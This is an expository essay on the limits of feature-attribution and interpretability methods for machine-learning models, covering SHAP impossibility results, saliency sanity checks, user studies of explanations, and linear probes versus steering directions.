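The first assumption is that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example outside it is enough, and so is a black image. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in the hypothesised way near *x* and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

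The proof generalises the example:

1. Choose two behaviours near *x*, such as rising and falling, and build a model for each that depends only on feature *j*. Linearity then lets us treat each one as a model with a single feature.
2. By completeness, the score for *j* is the output at *x* minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Tilt one of the straight lines outside the neighbourhood, at a place where the baseline has weight. This changes the average but nothing near *x*. The right tilt produces any score one likes, such as 0.
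4. Do this for both models, so that both get a score of 0.
5. The user's rule sees the same score both times, so it rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability *q*. Its specificity is at most 1 − *q* and its sensitivity at most *q*, so they add up to at most 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that any short summary of a complicated model must give some different models the same score. They add that these models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

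A better objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the networks they actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this with a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. They take an input of 1 and a baseline distribution whose mean square is more than ½, and their calculation also requires the baseline's mean to be 0. The sign of the SHAP score is then wrong about whether the output is rising at that input for at least 28% of the models. Real networks don't come from this distribution, so experiments are needed to measure how often SHAP misleads people about them.

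### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects). They trained ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

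This gave them correct answers to two questions. One was whether increasing or decreasing the feature gives a higher output on average, which would help a rejected applicant decide what to change. The other was whether the feature matters, meaning that moving it makes the output vary more than it does in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution scores, using 40 different cut-offs.

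SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as did LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on inputs sampled near the applicant, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for slopes to be informative.

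I think the direction test is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because it relies on the sign of the score.

As the salary example showed, that sign depends on whether the applicant is above or below the baseline. Even for a perfectly linear model, the sign would predict the direction of a feature's effect no better than chance if half the applicants were above an average baseline and half below. This would also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with a baseline of minimum values, which no applicant can be below. One objection is that a user who took the baseline into account would do better on nearly linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate this and respond that published work on fairness reads the scores directly. The objection also doesn't apply when users are judging whether a feature matters, because they then use only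 the size of the score.

The image results have a different weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, but people use heatmaps to find important regions and rarely care about a single pixel. Studies with human participants test that use better.

### When attributions are informative

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because that class is too simple. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, and a user who knows the baseline can recover those weights from SHAP values.

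Even a correct attribution score describes only how the model uses a feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that the gradient, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model is trained to predict. For example, the brightness of a scan might depend on both a tumour and the scanner's settings. A good model would use the settings to correct the brightness, so the settings would get a nonzero score despite being unrelated to cancer. The score would correctly reflect the model's use of the settings, but a doctor would be wrong to take it as a sign of disease.

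The gradient also reliably predicts the effect of very small changes, whatever the baseline. In the table above, it distinguishes the rising, falling and constant models. How small the change must be depends on the model. If a model's output is flat up to a salary of $41,000 and then jumps, the gradient at $40,000 is zero, even though a raise of $1,500 would change the output.

Another option is to choose a baseline that fits the question. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that scores are meaningful only relative to their assumptions, including the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) replaces the background distribution with one specific change, from a stated starting point to a stated end point. This could show an applicant how much of an improvement came from a higher salary and how much from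 lower debt. If only one feature changes, the whole difference in output is due to that feature and can be found by running the model on both versions.

Perturbation methods address the question more directly by changing the input and observing the output. Some hide random parts of an image, and others learn which region to blur to change the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues say that these methods do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks, but that nobody has proved mathematically when they are reliable.

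### Querying the model directly

Their remedy is the most direct kind of perturbation: changing a feature and running the model again to see whether the feature matters. Arcuschin and colleagues did this with religion in their loan applications.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the user wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to *δ* ever changes the output by *ε* or more. Assume the model has a Lipschitz constant *L*, meaning its output never changes by more than *L* per unit of the feature. The user tries *n* random values in the range and reports that the feature matters if the output changes at all.

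If the output never changes, this test never gives a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If the output does change by *ε* somewhere, it can't return to its original value within a distance of *ε*/*L* on either side. A stretch of length 2*ε*/*L* therefore reveals the change, and each random try lands there with probability 2*ε*/(*Lδ*). The chance that at least one of the tries does so is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

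With a tolerance *ε* of 0.01, a radius *δ* of 0.05 and *L* = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, so five tries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This assumes the whole revealing stretch lies inside the range. If the change is greatest at the very edge, only half the stretch does, and five tries give about 67%. With evenly spaced tries, three runs are enough in either case, because increases of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.041 leave no gap wide enough to miss such a change.

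The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. With ten features, a random try succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Trying every combination of three values per feature would always work but take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of features for any method that knows nothing more about the model. With these numbers, their bound implies a minimum of about 900 runs.

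Testing the ten features separately would take only 30 runs but would miss effects that appear only when two features change together. SHAP also takes many runs. For tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues combined 100 baseline examples with 500 subsets of features, which comes to about 50,000 runs for each example they explained.

Users rarely know *L* for a large network, which is a more serious difficulty. If *L* is 10 instead of 1, reaching 90% for a single feature takes 57 random tries instead of 5. Without knowing *L*, a user who finds no effect can't be sure there isn't one, but any effect they find is real. Attribution scores may still help users choose which features to test.

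### Heatmaps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised doubts about attribution before the theorem was published. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested whether heatmaps for images depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and working back, and checked whether the heatmap changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise arbitrary answers, and compared the heatmaps with those from normally trained networks. A heatmap that stays the same in these tests can't help anyone find a fault in what the model has learned.

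Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. It hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

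Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its relation to the original pattern almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the picture could easily have missed this.

Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) replied that the images were part of the reason heatmaps looked similar for trained and random networks. If a picture contains only a digit, a good heatmap will highlight the digit for a trained network and may well do so for a random one. They built new tasks in which each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, the heatmaps for trained and random networks differed, and both Guided Backpropagation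 and the gradient passed the check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise scores very well on the 2018 check, since two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other. They also showed that a faithful heatmap may stay partly the same when the later layers are scrambled, because if the early layers ignore the grass in a picture, for example, scrambling the later ones can't make it relevant. When they blurred parts of images to see which ones affected the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

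So passing the check is weak evidence for a method, and failing it counts against the method only if the two networks rely on different parts of the image. Random controls have still proved useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. The paper collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. It recommends routinely comparing findings with those from a randomised network, but calls this a low bar.

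### Rankings that change with retraining

When a bank retrains its model, an explanation that was right about the old model may be wrong about the new one. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a limit on rankings of features by importance. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the importance scores in a given model, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

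Suppose salary and debt ratio are closely correlated, and one training run produces a model that relies more on salary while another produces one that relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on debt ratio, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

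The proof's importance depends on how often training produces such opposed models. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on breast cancer data. Two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98, and they swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. Part of the instability came from using different test data each time, since the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 with a fixed test set.

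In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of importance flipped more than 10% of the time. But correlation alone doesn't make a pair unstable. Data from the lender Lending Club contained three correlated pairs, and none was unstable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The effect could matter a great deal to rejected loan applicants, because American lenders must give them reasons. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason would have depended on which model the lender used.

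Their solution is to average the scores over many models and report a tie when two features can't be separated. On the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area measurements still swapped places 30% of the time when the scores were averaged over 25 models. The rate reached zero at 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so they had no different set of 50 to compare. An average also describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, whereas an applicant who wants to know why a particular model rejected them needs scores from that model. For this purpose, it isn't a defect that scores change with retraining.

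### Attribution for language models

Language models often write out intermediate steps that influence the answer. A method that scores only the prompt's direct effect on the answer will miss influence that passes through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence. On two question-answering datasets, with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, its graphs beat ordinary attribution in all 40 tests that altered the input, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. These tests compare attribution methods with each other, so they don't show that the graphs reveal more than direct queries would.

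Removing text is also a less decisive test for a language model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) identifies the sentences in a prompt that seem to have influenced an output, then runs the model without those sentences or with only those sentences. Removing them has a limited effect because the model can often produce plausible text from memory. A model that still gives someone's birthplace after the relevant sentence is removed may have used that sentence the first time.

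*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The training requirement addresses the worry that a model reacts to a gap in the text only because gaps are unusual. But developers have to plan for it during training, so the definition is little help with most existing models.

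A language model can also list the information it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the model ends its answer with such a list, which the paper compares with the measured influence of each piece of information. It is an omission if the model leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution if it lists something that didn't. The list is therefore as easy to check as any other attribution, and the paper reports that training on counterfactual cases makes such lists more accurate.

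Researchers have also applied SHAP to a language model's internal features instead of its words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse autoencoder features, then steered the model with each one to measure its real effect. In the linear version of the experiment, the scores correlated at 0.26 with the features' importance but at only −0.05 with the direction of their effects. The weights of a simple linear probe correlated much better with direction, at 0.41. A possible reason, as in the salary example, is that a SHAP score in a linear model changes sign when a feature goes from above its average to below it, while the weight keeps the same sign.

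## Whether people predict and correct models better with explanations

The theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients rules out a guarantee, but people might still learn something useful from the scores in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover most other kinds of explanation. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by measuring how well people do a task with and without them. Explanations have helped with some tasks, mostly when people could easily see what the model was relying on. They have often raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

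### How the experiments work

Many of these experiments are simulation tests, in which participants predict a model's output on new inputs. In the counterfactual version used here, researchers change part of an input and participants predict what the model will do. In other experiments, researchers plant a flaw in a model, such as reliance on a hospital's label in its X-rays, and check whether participants find it.

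An explanation can spoil a prediction test by revealing the model's answer. LIME explanations usually display the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees one for a loan application can read off the decision. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical heatmap that encodes only the model's prediction. People would score perfectly with it but learn nothing about how the model works. Written explanations can reveal the answer too, since "the debt is too high" implies a rejection. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses only explanations that list parts of the input. A more general solution is to show explanations while participants are learning and hide them during the test.

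Participants can also predict a model's answers well without understanding the model. A good model is usually right, so someone who knows the correct answer can usually guess the model's. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. Without a group that sees placebo explanations, researchers can't tell whether people did better because of the information in the explanation or because looking at a chart made them pay more attention.

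### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students made 2,166 predictions about models that either classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used census data to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They predicted first without explanations and then with them. There were five kinds of explanation:

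- LIME, which weights the features that matter near one input
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction
- a prototype model, which shows the most similar example it has learned
- a "decision boundary" method, which edits the input step by step until the prediction flips
- a combination of all four

Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. LIME raised accuracy on census data by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised it by almost 10 points in counterfactual tests. No other gain was statistically significant. Even these two gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one would be significant on average if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were around 9 points either way, so some of the other methods may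 have helped without reaching significance.

In one failure, the model had rated a review positive, and Anchor's rule for the rating was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". In the changed review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help the students predict that the rating would become negative. They needed to know what the positive rating depended on, but the rule only described a condition under which it would stay the same.

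The students always saw the same cases without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this by assigning each of 1,150 people recruited online to a single condition. Participants studied five images along with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new ones, and did this three times. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. A control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which had nothing to do with the classifier. Accuracy in the last test was as follows:

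| Task | No heatmap | Uninformative map | Best heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% (GradCAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% (gradient × input) |

Three of the six heatmap methods significantly improved people's predictions in the test with huskies and wolves. Three did so in the leaf test, though by less, and none did in the fox test.

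Differences in faithfulness don't explain this pattern. Colin and colleagues also ran an erasure test of faithfulness, and the methods that scored better on it were no more useful to people and may have been slightly less useful.

They suggest instead that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. The husky classifier relied on the background, so a participant who saw the snow highlighted could work out the rule. When a fox's ears are highlighted, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Heatmaps also helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but the study had only three tasks and one pair of foxes, so something else about the fox task could be responsible.

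### Choosing the better model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed that results can be misleading without a placebo. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two models would predict Airbnb prices in New York more accurately. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance based on SHAP, a simple linear model (ridge or lasso), or random numbers, which served as the placebo.

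| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| 27 features | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

With 27 features, SHAP users were right 69.5% of the time, almost 20 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than people who saw random bars. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who saw random bars picked the model with the smaller error shown on screen, which was correct in six of the ten cases with 27 features and five of the ten with 19. SHAP may still have provided some real information, but comparing it only with guessing would have made its benefit look about twice as large. With 27 features, people who saw the ridge model's bars did worse than those who saw random bars, so a simple explanation can make people less accurate.

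### Finding a flaw

People can check a model for suspected bias by looking through its decisions, without any explanation method. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared explanations with a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the model favoured each class. The dataset, Two4Two, contains computer-generated animals made of blocks. The two species, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in the position of their legs, but the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with species so that the model would learn these biases.

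The study recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept the answers of 192. Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Those with the grid were right 80.8% of the time, and those with counterfactual images, which show how an animal would have to change to alter the model's prediction, were right 84.5% of the time. The difference was not significant. A third group saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that an algorithm had extracted from the model's hidden states. They were right 32.2% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so participants couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered.

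The counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find: 82% of participants who saw them noticed it, compared with 59% of those using the grid. But the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, and some participants concluded that the model relied on it. This was counted as a mistake, which I think is a little harsh. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the model's predictions, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike shape changes, though, background changes pushed the output in no consistent direction.

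In these images, participants at least knew which five attributes to consider. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that people don't know to look for. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some of the dog-breed classifiers they saw relied on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers warned one group about possible cues and told the other nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings of the flawed models:

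| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and were using TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the cue is unknown. The ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations than that conclusion, because without a warning, people using SmoothGrad or TCAV gave normal models a median of 4 and flawed ones a median of 3. People shown training examples gave both a median of 3, so the examples seem to have made them more cautious about every model.

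People's recommendations are also an indirect measure of whether they have found a model's flaw. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the cue and not minded.

In their tests without participants, heatmaps for X-rays with a hospital tag often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model. No method reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown cues, but its test measures the information in the explanations, not whether a person would notice it.

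An engineer who already suspects the tag can check more easily without an explanation, by adding the tag to images and counting how often the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to confirm which models were flawed.

### Where explanations helped

The clearest success was with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on one feature that everyone could recognise. TCAV helped people who had been warned about the cue, and because it names the concept it tests, they didn't have to work out what a highlighted region meant. The counterfactual animals made the colour bias visible by changing the colour. In each case, the explanation identified a feature that participants already had a word for.

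*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also found that an explanation helped. It randomly assigned people to see no explanation, feature importance scores, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative, such as a salary of $45,000, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, perhaps because a range tells a user more about nearby cases. But this result alone doesn't show that intervals work better than the other explanations, because it compares each one only with no explanation.

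What people already know matters even more when they try to catch a model's mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish understanding what the model will predict, what the right answer is, and when the model is wrong. They argue that an explanation alone can improve only people's understanding of what the model will predict. Suppose a bank uses the same model in two countries, and applicants with irregular income usually repay in one and default in the other. The model's explanations for identical applications will be the same in both countries, so a loan officer can't use them alone to see where the model is making mistakes. The officer also needs to know something about irregular income in that country.

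In one set of experiments, people agreed with a model more often when the researchers kept them from using prior knowledge. When people could use it, they agreed more often if the explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only if those intuitions are right.

### Features of newer vision models

Most of these experiments used small or old networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied six more recent vision models. Four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, and two were traditionally trained on labelled images. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model and showed people examples of what activated each feature. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses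 from 377 people.

The larger traditional model scored 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance. The foundation models, all of similar size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of the foundation models' features also fitted the images less well and agreed less with each other. Features that responded to a small area were easier to understand than ones spread across the image.

The paper compares only six models, too few to support its conclusion that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance. On one benchmark, the correlation between performance and the quality of people's descriptions was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with so few models. More capable models may well be harder to understand.

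The researchers also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which people chose which of two images would activate a feature. People could often rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. When the researchers replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. The first model had scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but the second model's score dropped more with the nearly uninformative examples.

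### Predicting language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers help people predict how it will answer other yes-or-no questions. The 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

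Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but it could easily be due to chance or to having a second try. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one participant read in an explanation that American schools give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether all students were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible detail turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

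They also had language models make the predictions. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that both answered, a model's answers matched people's only about 60% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in these tests, although researchers often use them because they are cheap.

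That limits what other recent results show about human users. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the five models used to predict their behaviour. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

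### Liking an explanation

People are not good at judging whether an explanation has helped them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and compared the ratings with the accuracy of the students' predictions. For film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may be unrelated to how much an explanation helps. Students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, but those explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions.

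The same thing happened with vision models. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a foundation model from Meta, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions. According to the literature reviewed in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), explanations can improve people's decisions in some settings while encouraging them to agree with a system uncritically. The paper also cites evidence of a trade-off between how highly users rate a system and how well they perform with it.

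Designers can learn whether people will want to use an explanation by asking users if it was clear or convincing. Researchers have to test users to find out whether the explanation helped them understand the model better.

### Would experts do better?

A fair objection to these experiments is that they were short and mostly used lay participants. Colin and colleagues' volunteers spent five to eight minutes on the 2021 heatmap study, while an engineer may work with a model for months. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

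The argument about human intuition strengthens this objection. Researchers often choose unfamiliar material, such as Peekies and Stretchies, so that prior knowledge won't distort the results. But if people need prior knowledge to recognise a model's mistakes, these tasks remove the knowledge that would make an explanation useful to a doctor or loan officer. The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero also had years of knowledge to draw on. The objection is weaker for tests of whether people can predict a model, since an explanation should be able to help with that even without prior knowledge.

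Even people with technical expertise can miss problems that explanations reveal. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use SHAP or a generalized additive model, which shows the effect of each feature on its own graph. The census data contained common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a strange jump in predicted income at that age. Only four participants noticed the jump. One participant saw that 38 had the largest positive effect, didn't know why, and decided it made sense.

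On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of six problems, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The study shows that experts can see a fault in a chart and explain it away. It had no group without the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave some of them charts relabeled so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. More experienced participants were less prone to this, which gives the objection some support.

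A better test would follow experts for weeks as they work on their own models and fix the problems they find. It would compare them with a group that can only query the model directly. In the experiments described here, people predicted outputs, picked out relevant features or rated models, but nobody changed a model and checked whether it improved. In the closest case, the 11 data scientists were asked to suggest improvements based on explanations of 20 errors, and eight recognised that this couldn't be done effectively.

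## Why detecting a concept in a model differs from being able to change it

Engineers often use the findings of explanation methods to decide how to change a model. They push the hidden states along a direction that detects a concept, or they edit the layer where a fact seems to be stored. But the direction that detects a concept best is often not the one that changes it best, and tracing a fact to a layer is little help in choosing which layer to edit.

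### Training a linear probe

The bank's probe for religious affiliation gives an application with hidden state *hᵢ* the score *w·hᵢ* + *c*. To train it, an engineer sets a label *yᵢ* to +1 if the application mentions an affiliation and −1 if it doesn't. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only *w* and *c*, to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w·hᵢ* + *c*))) + (*r*/2)‖*w*‖².

The first part is small when the scores have the right sign and are far from zero. The second part penalises long vectors *w*. A hidden state often contains more numbers than there are training examples, so some *w* usually separates them perfectly. Without the penalty, making that *w* longer would always lower the loss, and training would never converge.

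In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try several values of the penalty strength *r* and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on examples set aside for the purpose. They then measure accuracy on examples not used in training. Across six language models and six datasets, their probes averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, against 82.7% for a detector built from the mean difference. But when they dropped a random fifth of the examples and recomputed both directions, the mean difference generally changed less than the probe's direction.

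### What high accuracy shows

High probe accuracy on new examples shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the model's hidden states. It doesn't show how much of the task the model performed, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word as one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always have label 17. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorise the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

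| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is the most accurate, but its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because the probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

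*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on a control task with random labels must come from the probe itself. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on such a task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The score was probably high because hidden states encode the word's identity, which is most of the information the control task requires. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept.

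A selective probe can still detect something that the model never uses. If an application mentions a mosque, the hidden states will almost certainly contain that information for a while, whether or not it affects the decision. In an extreme case, one number in the hidden state could record religion perfectly, and the next layer could multiply that number by zero. A probe would then have perfect accuracy, but changing the number would have no effect. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, for example by erasing the information from the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

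### Why the best detector may steer poorly

Even when a model does use a concept, the best detector and the best steering direction can differ. Let *Δμ* be the mean difference, and let the within-class covariance *Σ* describe how much hidden states vary among examples that all have the concept, or all lack it. A good detector puts the two class averages far apart compared with this variation, so it should maximise

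*J*(*w*) = (*w·Δμ*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Σw*).

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

(*w*ᵀ*Σw*) *Δμ* = (*w·Δμ*) *Σw*.

The quantities in brackets are single numbers, so *Σw* must be parallel to *Δμ*. The best detector, called the Fisher discriminant, is therefore proportional to *Σ*⁻¹*Δμ*, the inverse of the within-class covariance times the mean difference. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

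Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently within each class. If the two class means differ by (2, 1) and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25, dividing each difference by its variance gives a detector along (0.5, 4). This direction is about 56 degrees away from the difference between the means.

| Direction | (*w·Δμ*)² | *w*ᵀ*Σw* | Ratio *J* | AUROC if Gaussian |
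|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant (0.5, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference (2, 1) | 25 | 16.25 | about 1.5 | 0.81 |

The detector gives the first number almost no weight. The class averages for that number differ by 2, but examples within one class typically vary by that much too. The averages for the second number differ by only 1, but it varies so little within a class that it distinguishes the classes better.

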